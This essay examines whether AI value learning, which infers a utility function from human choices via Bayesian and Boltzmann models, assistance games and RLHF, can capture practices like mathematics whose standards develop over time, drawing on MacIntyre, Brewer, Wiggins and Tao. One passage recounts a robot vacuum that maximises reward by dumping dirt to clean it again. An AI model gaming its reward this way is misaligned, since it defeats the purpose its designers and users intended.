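# Can a fixed utility function capture open-ended normative practices? Value learning and standards that develop

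## What does value learning assume about human values?

Value learning is a proposal from artificial intelligence (AI) research for giving machines suitable aims. Designers would have an AI infer what people care about, rather than writing it all out themselves. The AI would use evidence such as what people choose, say and correct, and then act on its estimate. The estimate usually takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Value learning draws on economics, decision theory and robotics, and a version of it is used in training today's chatbots.

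Critics doubt that human values take the form of a fixed function that an AI could estimate. Practices such as mathematics and friendship are shared activities with their own standards of doing well, and people partly work out those standards by taking part, so the function may never be finished. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient, develops this criticism through the example of research mathematics and opens with the claim that rational people do not have goals at all. How serious this criticism is depends on what value learners assume, which varies.

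### Utility, reward and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Suppose someone ranks a finite list of options. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, she also ranks C at least as high as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function can always represent preferences that meet both conditions. We can construct one by giving higher numbers to the options she ranks higher. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300.

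An AI that has to weigh a small chance of something excellent against a large chance of something decent needs to know how strong preferences are, as well as their order. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive strengths of preference from choices between lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. This is also the lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their chances (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4).

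The construction works only if her preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem adds continuity and independence to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that for any outcome B ranked between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if she ranks B at least as high as A, she keeps that ranking when someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected u. The only other functions that work have the form a·u + b with a positive, which changes only the zero and unit of the scale.

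The theorem starts with preferences and derives a utility function that summarises them, so it doesn't assume that people consult such a function before choosing. It also doesn't show that real people satisfy the axioms. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais described a famous case where they tend not to. In the encyclopedia's version, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize. Many people take a certain $2,400 over a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. This switch violates the independence axiom, because the two options pay the same as each other on those 66 tickets both before and after the change. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

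Completeness is also open to doubt, especially for values that people are still working out. The encyclopedia's example is whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think she need not. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the other rules. The preference relation in the theorem also does not include time. If a person's ranking changes over ten years, the theorem yields one function for the old ranking and another for the new one, and neither describes how she got from one to the other.

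Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, uses a reward function, which is closely related to a utility function. The reward function scores each step an agent takes, and the agent aims for a high total. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* treats the choice between utility and reward as immaterial so long as either may depend on the whole history. This condition matters because rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on the present state.

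### Why infer values at all?

Hand-specified goals go wrong in ways that look obvious afterwards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The paper compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

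Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, doubts that more careful wording would fix this problem, because philosophers do not agree on how to spell out a value such as happiness in other abstract terms, let alone in terms a computer can evaluate. When a task is too complicated to program, computer scientists usually build a machine that learns to do it, as they did with the game of go. Value learning applies this approach to the goal itself.

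The most demanding form of the proposal is called ambitious value learning. The AI infers an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, and maximises it. An AI with the right function could serve human values better than humans do, whereas one that copied people could at best match them. *What is ambitious value learning?* presents this as an answer to what behaviour we would want from an AI, and sets aside how to compute it. The designer may assume unlimited computing power and data, including simulations that place a person in any situation with false memories of how she got there. These assumptions are very unrealistic, but they help in assessing objections. If an objection still holds when data and computation are unlimited, it concerns values, and better engineering will not remove it. *Value Learning*, the sequence that includes this essay, moves on from the difficulty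 of the task to consider whether utility functions were the right starting point.

### From choices to a utility function

The designers begin with a set of candidate utility functions and a prior, which gives each candidate a probability before any evidence. Petersen describes such an agent, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted from a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. The agent might give 3% to a function U₁, 17% to U₂ and so on, and until it learns more, act on the weighted average 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ + ….

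Choices become evidence about these candidates only through a model of how people choose. If the AI assumed that people always take the best option, a single slip would rule out the true function for good. Researchers therefore allow for error, and according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they most often do so with the Boltzmann model, on which people choose better options more often, with random mistakes:

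P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

Here c is an option, U(c) is its utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options on offer gives a probability. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best. Where an option has uncertain results, its expected utility replaces U(c). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify this formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a person whose choices are on average within a set margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β.

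Bayes' rule then combines the pieces. After a choice c, the new probability of a candidate U is

P(U | c) = P(c | U) × P(U) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one.

Suppose a mathematician has time to write up either an elegant proof of a known result or a strong new theorem with an ugly proof. An AI considers two hypotheses about her. Under E, the elegant proof has utility 1 and the strong theorem 0. Under S, the utilities are reversed. The AI starts with 50% on each hypothesis and takes β = 1. She will then choose the elegant proof with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, if E is true, and 1/(e + 1), about 0.27, if S is true. She chooses the elegant proof, which is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely under E as under S, so the probability of E rises to 73%. A second such choice raises it to 88%, and a third raises it to about 95%, or odds of e³,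 roughly 20 to 1.

This result depends heavily on setting β to 1, which makes the mathematician so erratic that, even if she cared only for elegance, she would write up the strong theorem more than a quarter of the time. With β = 3, one elegant choice would have been enough to reach 95%. The AI cannot infer β from her choices separately from the size of the utilities, because only the product of the two enters the formula. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every prediction the same. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the unit of utility arbitrary, but the Boltzmann model ties it to an error rate that the modeller has to supply.

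If she then chooses the strong theorem three times in a row, the odds return to exactly even. Any other order of three elegant and three strong choices gives the same result, because the update multiplies the same six factors. Someone who knew her might say that she had changed her mind about what good mathematics is, perhaps because of what the elegant proofs taught her. But neither hypothesis can represent that change, because under both her utilities are constant and three of her six choices are mistakes. A designer could add hypotheses in which her utilities change over time, but the standard set-up doesn't include them. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, aligning an AI with a person's inferred rewards assumes that preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and of other people.

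### Demonstrations, assistance games and comparisons

Several research programmes that look different are versions of this calculation. The oldest, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises, exactly or nearly, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward under a given reward function. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

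Jeon and colleagues bring such methods under one scheme by asking, for each kind of behaviour, what the person could have done instead. In their example, a robot has to cross a small grid with a rug in it to reach a goal. The unknown reward function has three weights, for keeping off the rug, for not getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, one of which crosses the rug. If she picks the path around it, the AI can discard every candidate reward function on which walking on the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates a path instead, the alternatives are all the paths she might have taken, including those that never reach the goal, so the AI can also discard the candidates on which reaching it is bad. A demonstration gives the AI more information but is riskier to learn from, because the AI has to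 guess what the alternatives were. Switching the robot off also counts as a choice, between letting it finish its path and making it stop partway and stay still. The full Bayesian update often takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it or keep only the single reward function that fits best.

Assistance games change what the AI does with the values it infers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced these games as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, point out that a robot that watches someone fetch coffee in the morning should aim for her to have coffee, not seek coffee for itself. In their game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act optimally using only that distribution and the current state of the world.

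The human has a reason to teach the robot, because both gain when it learns. In one of the paper's examples, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human can make two items, and then the robot can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ = 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If the human considered only her own move, she would make two paperclips. Suppose also that the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely and assumes that she chose the best action available to her. It then concludes only that θ is above one half. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own move and gains 3.2 on the robot's. The human actively teaches the robot in this kind of value learning, so critics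 who picture a machine silently recording what people do are describing an older method. However, the value of θ that she teaches stays fixed throughout.

Learning from comparisons is the branch of value learning used to train language models. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dominant technique for steering a language model once it has learned to predict text, and describes four steps. Human annotators rank possible outputs. Developers combine the rankings where several people have judged the same output. They use the result to build a reward model, which can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider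 it part of the same approach because it assumes that some reward function describes people's preferences well.

The training of language models in 2025 and 2026 only partly fits the scheme. Developers use comparisons and usually assume that a reward function lies behind them, but they have mostly dropped the uncertainty. They typically fit one reward model and train against it, whereas the robot in an assistance game keeps a distribution over rewards and revises it as it works. The judgments also need not be human. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that language models generate some of the preferences that developers use. Developers also train models on tasks with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. For these tasks, they specify the reward themselves instead of inferring anything about human values.

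Coyne raises a further difficulty about what annotators are doing when they rank. They may be extending the developers' judgments to new cases, or supplying evidence about some independent fact, such as what a community finds offensive. Both readings suit value learning, since the reward model has something to get right. But annotators may also act as a representative body with the authority to decide how the system should behave. Then their verdict settles the matter even though they don't claim to have found the correct answer, and a reward model fitted to it records their decision. A critic who thinks that participants in a practice partly make its standards makes a similar claim about mathematicians.

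Work on value learning in the older, more explicit sense continues. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each value as a separate component of reward and a person's value system as a set of weights on those components. The mathematician's utility would then be w × elegance + (1 − w) × strength, with w unknown. They test the method in simulations of firefighting and road route choice. The method also learns from data how to score each value in a given setting, so a designer does not have to define elegance exactly beforehand, but it does start from a list of relevant values.

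### Three meanings of "fixed"

People who argue about whether a fixed utility function can capture human values often have different functions in mind.

A function may be fixed because someone wrote it in at the start, as with the vacuum robot's reward. Much popular criticism of AI alignment is directed at this kind of function and asks whose values the engineers propose to install. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the best-known advocate of building machines that learn human preferences, replies that he doesn't propose to install any. Gardels prints the reply in *Human-Compatible AI*, along with a passage from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* that describes "putting in values" as exactly the mistake to avoid, since getting them right is so hard and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. Russell wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and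 to treat the predictions as highly uncertain and incomplete. There could be billions of such models, one for each person alive. By "value" he means only what economists mean, the degree to which someone finds a thing desirable, whether it is a pizza or a paradise. He can therefore accept the argument that no one could write down the standards of mathematics in advance.

Russell's approach involves a function that is unknown but constant. In the assistance game, chance draws the reward parameters θ once, before play begins, and the paper calls them "static". The robot keeps updating its distribution over θ, but θ itself does not change. Bostrom makes the same point about his own value-learning agent, in a remark that Petersen quotes: "Learning does not change the goal." It changes the agent's beliefs about the goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose task is to realise whatever values someone has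 described in a sealed envelope. However uncertain the AI is about the contents, they are already written down. This is the assumption for a critic of value learning to challenge. Russell is aware that it may fail, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite him among the proponents who count changing preferences as a problem for the approach.

Uncertainty about human values gives an AI a reason to ask questions and accept correction, but it only postpones the point at which a single utility function governs what the AI does, so any fault in the idea of such a function remains. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a later essay in the same sequence, considers an AI that has taken in all the information there could be. The AI averages the remaining candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and maximises the average, which is itself a single utility function. In the mathematician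 example, after three choices, that function gives a weight of about 0.95 to elegance and 0.05 to strength.

A reader of *What is ambitious value learning?* doubted that any amount of observation could reveal a person's complete utility function, because her values would be different if she had had different life experiences. The essay's author suggested starting from the person as she is today, including her memories. The author also conceded that anyone who thinks different experiences make for a different person with different values has a very good reason to expect the whole framework to fail, along with every other plan for an AI that maximises expected utility.

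A utility function can also be fixed in a more permissive sense, as a constant rule for scoring whole histories rather than individual results. What the rule favours may still differ from one decade to the next. It could give a high score to a career in which the mathematician pursues elegance first and then turns to strong theorems because of what the elegant proofs taught her, and a low score to the same papers in the reverse order. Neither E nor S could do that. The discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* contains a short argument that such a function must exist. If every possible sequence of actions can be ranked, one can choose a utility function for which the top sequence is optimal. The argument requires only that the ranking exists, which the essay's author finds very reasonable.

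Another participant objected that ranking the sequences would involve one difficult judgment after another, made in fear of error by a standard nobody can properly describe. The author replied that in principle there is some best way of making those judgments. This exchange comes close to the real disagreement. If a best way exists, the function can cover changing standards too. But if the judgments have no right answer until people have lived through the changes, there is no ranking yet for the function to summarise.

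### Representation, estimation and guidance

The dispute involves three questions that people often treat as one. The first, representation, is whether a suitable utility function exists for an open-ended practice, one whose participants partly work out and revise its standards. The second, estimation, is whether an AI could learn that function from evidence. The third, guidance, is whether an AI should act by maximising it.

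A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The ranking argument, if it works, shows that representation is possible with a function over all possible histories, but leaves open whether anyone could find out which function it is. Guidance can fail even when estimation has gone well. In the earlier example, the AI is 95% confident in hypothesis E. If utilities add up across results, it will choose to produce twenty-one strong theorems over one elegant proof, because the theorems have a combined expected utility of 0.996 and the proof has 0.953. It does this even though it is nearly sure that the mathematician cares nothing for the theorems. A robot in an assistance game would ask her first, if asking took little effort. A human collaborator would probably ask too, but might also wonder whether counting theorems was a sensible way to think about her work.

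Critics of value learning reject different claims. *After Orthogonality* discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, and allows that one might be able to divide that account, after the fact, into a utility function over mathematical achievements and a theory of which achievements lead to which. But it argues that the division would be artificial and misleading as an account of how mathematicians reason about what to do. This objection is compatible with the claim that a utility function can represent good mathematics, and counts mainly against the claim that one can guide mathematicians' decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to representation itself, because a reward function may fail to capture even one person's values. Yet they accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another on a single scale.

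## What is an open-ended practice, and how do its standards develop?

The idea that people partly make the standards of an activity by taking part in it is older than the debate about AI. Its best-known modern source is *After Virtue* (1981), by the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from the book, MacIntyre introduces the concept of a practice to explain what a virtue is. As a first approximation, he defines virtues as the acquired qualities people need to obtain the goods that practices offer.

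### Standards that participants extend

MacIntyre defines a practice as a coherent, complex and cooperative activity that a society has established, with standards of excellence that suit the activity and partly define it. By trying to meet these standards, people realise goods internal to the activity and extend both their ability to do it well and their conception of what it is for. Football, chess, architecture, farming, physics and painting are practices by this definition, and he also treats friends who pursue shared goods as taking part in one. Tic-tac-toe, bricklaying and planting turnips are not practices. He doesn't explain these exclusions, but one reason to exclude tic-tac-toe is that a child can soon learn to play it perfectly, after which there is no better way of playing to conceive of.

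MacIntyre illustrates internal goods with a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week, and the same again for a win. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time come to care about the particular skill and imagination that chess calls for, and cheating will then defeat only the child. Candy is an external good, like the money and prestige that adult players win, because there are always other ways to get it. The goods of chess are internal because we can describe them only in terms of chess or a very similar game, and can recognise them only by playing. If the child never cheated, an observer who recorded the moves might be unable to tell when the child was playing for candy and when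 for the goods of chess itself.

Newcomers to a practice cannot yet recognise its goods, so they have to defer to people who can. Someone who starts listening to music and trusts her first reactions will never learn to hear what is good in Bartók's last quartets. MacIntyre therefore rejects the view that judgments within a practice merely express taste. But he also holds that practitioners can criticise the standards they inherit, and that practices never have goals "fixed for all time".

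Portrait painting shows how far a practice's goals can change. In medieval paintings of saints the face was an icon, and nobody asked whether it resembled the saint's real face. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century then made resemblance central, down to the heavy eyelids and the lines around the mouth of a particular woman. In MacIntyre's view, Rembrandt combined the two in a naturalistic portrait that was also an icon, of a kind nobody could previously have conceived. If this is right, no medieval painter could have aimed for what Rembrandt achieved, and a survey of painters' preferences in 1300 would not have revealed it.

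Practices can be more or less open-ended. In chess, checkmate has ended games for centuries, but players' ideas about good play have changed a great deal. All practices in MacIntyre's sense are open-ended to some extent, because his definition requires that people extend their conceptions of a practice's ends and goods. Deciding whether friendship or mathematics fits the definition requires examining friendship or mathematics itself.

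Some changes in a practice's standards are for the worse. Practices depend on institutions, such as clubs for chess and hospitals for medicine, which have to deal in money, power and status, and these can corrupt the practices they support. MacIntyre expects practices to go through periods of decline as well as progress. An AI that adopted practitioners' current standards would adopt them even when they had become worse.

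### Ends that become clearer in pursuit

MacIntyre describes what a community does over generations, and the philosopher Talbot Brewer describes a similar process within one person's life in *The Retrieval of Ethics*. His university's announcement of the book (University of Virginia, 2009) summarises one of his main complaints, that writers on ethics concentrate on single actions and the deliberation behind them and neglect activities that unfold over time. The standard value-learning calculation has the same narrow focus, because it scored the mathematician's choices one by one.

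Brewer calls an activity dialectical if its value is not fully clear at the outset and becomes clearer as one engages in it. The review of *The Retrieval of Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with his example of philosophy. Someone takes up philosophy because she dimly senses something good in it. From her first attempts she learns more about what that good is, and so about what counts as doing philosophy properly, which helps her do it better. Friendship and love have the same structure. Each person treats what the other says and does as a clue to what is worth being or doing, so their understanding of a good life changes as the relationship continues.

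Brewer contrasts this with a "world-making" conception of agency, on which every action gets its point from the state of affairs it is meant to bring about. A utility function over outcomes fits that conception well. Brewer denies that a love of philosophy is a desire for some state of affairs. In *Talbot Brewer Responds* (2011), he says that inquiry aims at understanding rather than at collecting as many truths as possible, because a large stock of known propositions can still be trivial.

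The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that Brewer leaves enough room for ordinary aims. A person who loves philosophy may want to write a paper on a certain topic, and she either writes it or fails to. Brewer's account makes it hard to see how anyone could fulfil such a desire. The objection seems right, but critics of value learning can accept it. A practice includes many definite goals, such as writing a paper or proving a lemma, and a utility function can easily describe them. The critics doubt that it can also capture the standard participants use to decide which goals are worth having.

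Brewer's account also leaves open whether people create that standard or only come to understand it better. He took the dialectical structure from Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, who described a longing for God in which God always exceeds what the person can comprehend. For them, God does not change as the believer understands more. The value of philosophy might likewise have been complete all along, with only the philosopher's grasp of it improving.

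A dispute about deliberation offers a clearer case of people making an end more definite. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, and many readers took him to mean that reason only finds means. The title of Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper, "Deliberation is of Ends", states the contrary view. Wiggins (1976), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle's phrase covers two relations. A thing can contribute to an end by causing it, as a drug causes relief from pain, or by being part of what achieving the end consists in.

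The traveller in the decision theorists' example already ranks Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Wiggins is interested in someone at an earlier stage, who wants an interesting holiday but hasn't worked out what would count as one. Before comparing flights can help her, she has to decide whether an interesting holiday would be, say, a walk along the coast or a week of museums. If the walk turns out to be impractical, she may go back and specify the end differently. Her end is still the same, because she has wanted an interesting holiday throughout, and that remains her reason for whichever trip she chooses.

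If nothing already settles what an interesting holiday is, her choice may seem arbitrary. Henry Richardson takes up this worry in *Rational Deliberation of Ends* and points out that a person's other ends bear on how best to specify any one of them. If the traveller also wants to spend time with her father, and he walks with difficulty, she has a reason to prefer the museums. Richardson also discusses the doubt that ordinary people ever carry such thinking as far as an ultimate end. A practice doesn't require them to go that far. Mathematicians need only deliberate about what good work in their field is, which they do whenever they referee a paper or choose a problem for a student. Reasons like these can rule out many specifications and still leave more than one. The case against a fixed utility function depends on how often that happens and how much it matters.

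### What makes mathematics good?

Even in mathematics, where the standard for a valid proof is barely negotiable, people have to decide which of the endlessly many valid proofs are worth having. *What is good mathematics?* (2007), an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, lists twenty-one ways in which mathematics can be good, including elegance, rigour, usefulness, depth and clear exposition, but gives no canonical order of importance. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?* (2024), Tao recalled that some colleagues used to dismiss work because it had no applications, or because its proof was too complicated or too simple. He wrote the essay partly in reply to them.

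Tao also thinks that the quality of mathematical work depends on its place in a "greater mathematical story". The best work builds on earlier achievements and leads to further good work of many kinds. His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, according to which any set that contains a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, also contains evenly spaced runs of every finite length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Mathematicians went on to prove the theorem by methods from several branches of the subject, and Ben Green and Tao used it to show that the prime numbers contain such runs too. Without this later work, the theorem might be a curiosity.

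In *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer turns Tao's account into a set of conditions. Mathematical work is excellent partly because it builds on excellent earlier work, and partly because it tends to lead to excellent later work that builds on it. It typically also has local virtues that are easier to measure, such as an elegant proof or a strong theorem. The virtues most closely associated with excellence vary between fields and periods.

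Grietzer adds a condition that the world must meet for "mathematical excellence" to refer to anything. Among the mathematical actions open to people, the most excellent must also be roughly the most effective at promoting excellent mathematics in the future. The restriction to mathematical actions matters, and "roughly" allows for exceptions. Suppose a billionaire promises a hundred billion dollars to research mathematics if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The long division would help mathematics enormously without being good mathematics. Grietzer thinks that in ordinary circumstances, doing excellent mathematics also promotes it.

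Tao's interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, remarked that it sounds almost circular to call mathematics good because it connects to other good mathematics. The local virtues, such as elegance, give this definition content that doesn't depend on those connections. In a simple scoring scheme, a paper gets 1 point for its own elegance and strength, plus half the points of every paper that builds on it. A paper that nobody has built on scores 1. If two papers that each score 1 build on it, it scores 2. If another paper then builds on one of those two, the original paper's score rises to 2.25. Grietzer mentions PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages, as a possible model of how people get from simpler goods to a notion of overall excellence, although he doubts that it is the full story.

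In the toy version, the scoring rule stays the same while the literature grows. Tao writes that mathematicians should continually debate and update what counts as good work in a field, because the answer depends on the state of the field and because a consensus can leave the field unbalanced. On Grietzer's reading, good work gives mathematicians a better grasp of the standard as well as more results. He compares this to health. A healthy tiger tends to remain healthy, which is part of what we mean by health. This is not a complete definition, since we can tell a healthy tiger from a healthy human.

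Grietzer goes further than Tao, holding that the succession of norms through which a practice develops, as participants make their best attempts at excellent work, partly defines its ultimate norms. Participants offer work, others take up some of it and ignore the rest, and the standard changes with what they take up. No individual's theory of where the field should go controls the process. The process can go wrong when people get their way by other means. Grietzer compares scientists who spread their beliefs by submitting research with scientists who also use propaganda, bribery and threats. Even if both groups sincerely want the truth to prevail, only the first leaves the outcome to scientific judgment. This partly answers the problem of decline, since Grietzer can discount norms that prevailed through bribery, but it doesn't help when a field adopts a bad standard through honest argument.

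### Correct usage in a language

Languages are a useful second case because the rules of English clearly did not exist before there were English speakers. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, uses language learning as the main example in *Learning Normativity*. A child hears many mistakes and mostly learns to tell them from correct usage, so correct usage cannot just be common usage. It also cannot be the grammar rules people can state, because those hold in most cases but never seem to cover them all, and linguists are still looking for the rules that native speakers follow without knowing them. Native speakers can usually recognise a correct sentence, but they sometimes misjudge one. Common usage, stated rules and native speakers' judgements are all good evidence about correct usage, and nearly everyone learns it even though it could differ from any of them.

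Demski takes this as a model for what AI should be able to do. We can even recognise what better-than-human performance would look like, such as flawless grammar with clearer arguments and livelier prose than human writers manage. So critics of value learning can't argue that a standard is unlearnable just because nobody can state it fully or apply it without error. But Demski distinguishes learning norms from learning values. Norms come out of a complex negotiation between people, and he sees no need to treat them as the result of maximising any set of values.

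Languages also change over time. English once had a singular noun, "pease", which speakers mistook for a plural and shortened to "pea". The first people to say "pea" were wrong by the usage of their day, but the word is now correct. It would be odd to claim that English speakers had discovered that "pea" was correct all along. When the computer mouse was new, speakers could form its plural like the animal's, "mice", or with the regular ending, "mouses". Most settled on "mice", but before they did, there was probably no fact about which plural was correct.

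### Ignorance, changed aims and specification

An observer sees the mathematician in the earlier example choose elegant proofs three times and then strong theorems three times. At least three different things could have happened between the third choice and the fourth. She may have learned that the standard already gave strength more weight than she had thought. She may have changed her aims, perhaps because strong theorems win better jobs. Or her standard may have left open how to weigh elegance against strength, and she made it more definite, as the traveller did with her holiday.

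| | Before | What changes | The earlier choices, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A definite standard exists, and she misjudges it | Her knowledge | Mistakes |
| Changed aims | She follows one definite standard | She adopts another | Right by the old standard, perhaps wrong by the new one |
| Specification | The standard leaves the question open | The standard becomes more definite | Not mistakes when she made them |

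The history of computer-assisted proof shows how hard it is to tell these situations apart. Thomas Hales relied heavily on a computer to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Tao recalls that for many years mathematicians did not accept it as a real proof, and that computer-assisted proofs in general were still controversial in 2007. Hales eventually had the whole argument formally verified by computer. Other such proofs followed, mathematicians made a habit of publishing the code and data, and by 2024 computer-assisted proofs were widely accepted.

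Three accounts fit the sequence of rejection, argument and acceptance. The first is that the sceptics were ignorant. If a proof is whatever establishes a theorem beyond reasonable doubt, Hales had one, and his colleagues took years to see it. The second is that mathematicians changed their aims. They used to want an argument that a person could follow, and they settled for certainty. The third is that the concept of proof had always combined certainty with understanding by a human reader, and no one had needed to choose between them because the two nearly always came together until computers arrived. On this account, the existing standard left open whether Hales had a proof, and mathematicians decided afterwards. The new rules about code and data look like specification, since nobody had a view about them beforehand, but someone who favours the first account can call them better ways of checking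 what mathematicians had always wanted to check.

### The argument against a finished function

MacIntyre's and Grietzer's accounts suggest the following argument against a fixed utility function, though neither writer sets it out as a list of premises.

1. At any given time, the standard of an open-ended practice leaves some questions about what counts as doing well without a correct answer.
2. Practitioners later answer some of these questions by taking part, and their doing so helps to make the answers correct.
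3. They could have arrived at different answers by participating equally well, and those answers would then have been correct.
4. A utility function that ranks every option in the practice has to include an answer to each of these questions.
5. So at the given time no such function is the correct one, and an AI that settles on one adds answers that the practice does not yet contain.
6. If the AI then maximises that function, it acts on those answers before practitioners have reached any.

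The argument works only if specification happens. In cases of ignorance, the first premise is false because every question already has a correct answer, and the AI's task is to find it. Changed aims do not support the premise either. If the mathematician had one complete standard in her first period and a different one in her second, each standard has its own utility function. A designer then has to decide which one the AI should serve, which may be a hard moral question, but there is something for the AI to estimate in both periods.

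The critics' argument needs the third premise, that different competent ways of continuing a practice can lead to different standards. Suppose instead that mathematicians had not yet settled how to weigh elegance against strength, but every competent way of continuing their practice would lead them to the same weights. An AI could then treat those weights as the answer already, and aim at what mathematicians would agree on after reflection.

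The first premise also implies that where a standard is open, there is no answer to discover. The AI began with even odds on whether the mathematician cares about elegance or strength, which is sensible if the question has an answer the AI doesn't know. But if her standard is open on this point, neither hypothesis is true, and evidence that moves the AI towards 100% on one of them makes it more confident in something false.

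### Was the standard there all along?

A realist about standards holds that practitioners discover them. On this view, practitioners who seem to be specifying a standard are learning what it already was, and an AI could in principle estimate it like any other unknown quantity. Tao provides the best support for this position, which is awkward for critics who build on his essay. He finds it remarkable that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to produce mathematics that is good in others, and he tentatively conjectures that a universal notion of mathematical quality lies behind them all. In his interview with Quanta Magazine he went further, saying that there is "some platonic good mathematics out there" and that mathematicians' different value systems are different routes to it.

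Tao's main evidence is that mathematicians who pursue beauty, applications or technical power end up, in his experience, valuing the same work. Mathematicians studied the geometry of curved spaces as pure theory, and Einstein later needed it for general relativity. We reason from similar agreement when thermometers built on different principles give the same reading and we conclude that there is a temperature. Tao also observes that mathematics gets simpler as it matures. Euclid's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal once made students give up on geometry, but a modern text proves it in two lines. He infers that much of the difficulty came from our own limitations, and that we see more of the real subject as the difficulty falls away.

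The realist can also explain why practitioners' verdicts change even if the standard doesn't. The value of a piece of work may depend on both the work and the state of the field when it appears. Tao recalls that abstraction made huge strides in the 1960s and 1970s, when mathematicians learned to treat numbers and polynomials as members of one class of objects. It then went a little too far, and mathematicians turned back towards connections and applications. A constant standard could have favoured abstraction when there was much to unify and opposed it later. Anyone who says that abstraction went *too far* is already appealing to a standard that the enthusiasts were missing.

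Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, defends a similar position in a reply to Wiggins. On this view, even if there could be one highest end, a wise person would still have to judge each situation afresh, because circumstances affect how anyone can realise it. MacIntyre's later work also gives the realist some support. Bernacchio and Sinnicks, in *Practice Reason and the Good*, quote his admission in 2007 that his account of the human good in terms of practices and traditions was inadequate until he had given it a metaphysical grounding. He came to base ethical norms on human nature. But human nature is a more plausible source for a norm about honesty than for one about how to paint a face, so the admission doesn't show that the standards of painting existed before the painters.

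If the realist is right, the lack of a perfect authority on good mathematics is no obstacle in principle. Demski notes that Bayesian reasoning doesn't require a perfectly reliable signal. An agent can learn about one thing from imperfect evidence about another if it starts with the right prior. Where that prior would come from is a serious problem, but it is a problem for estimation.

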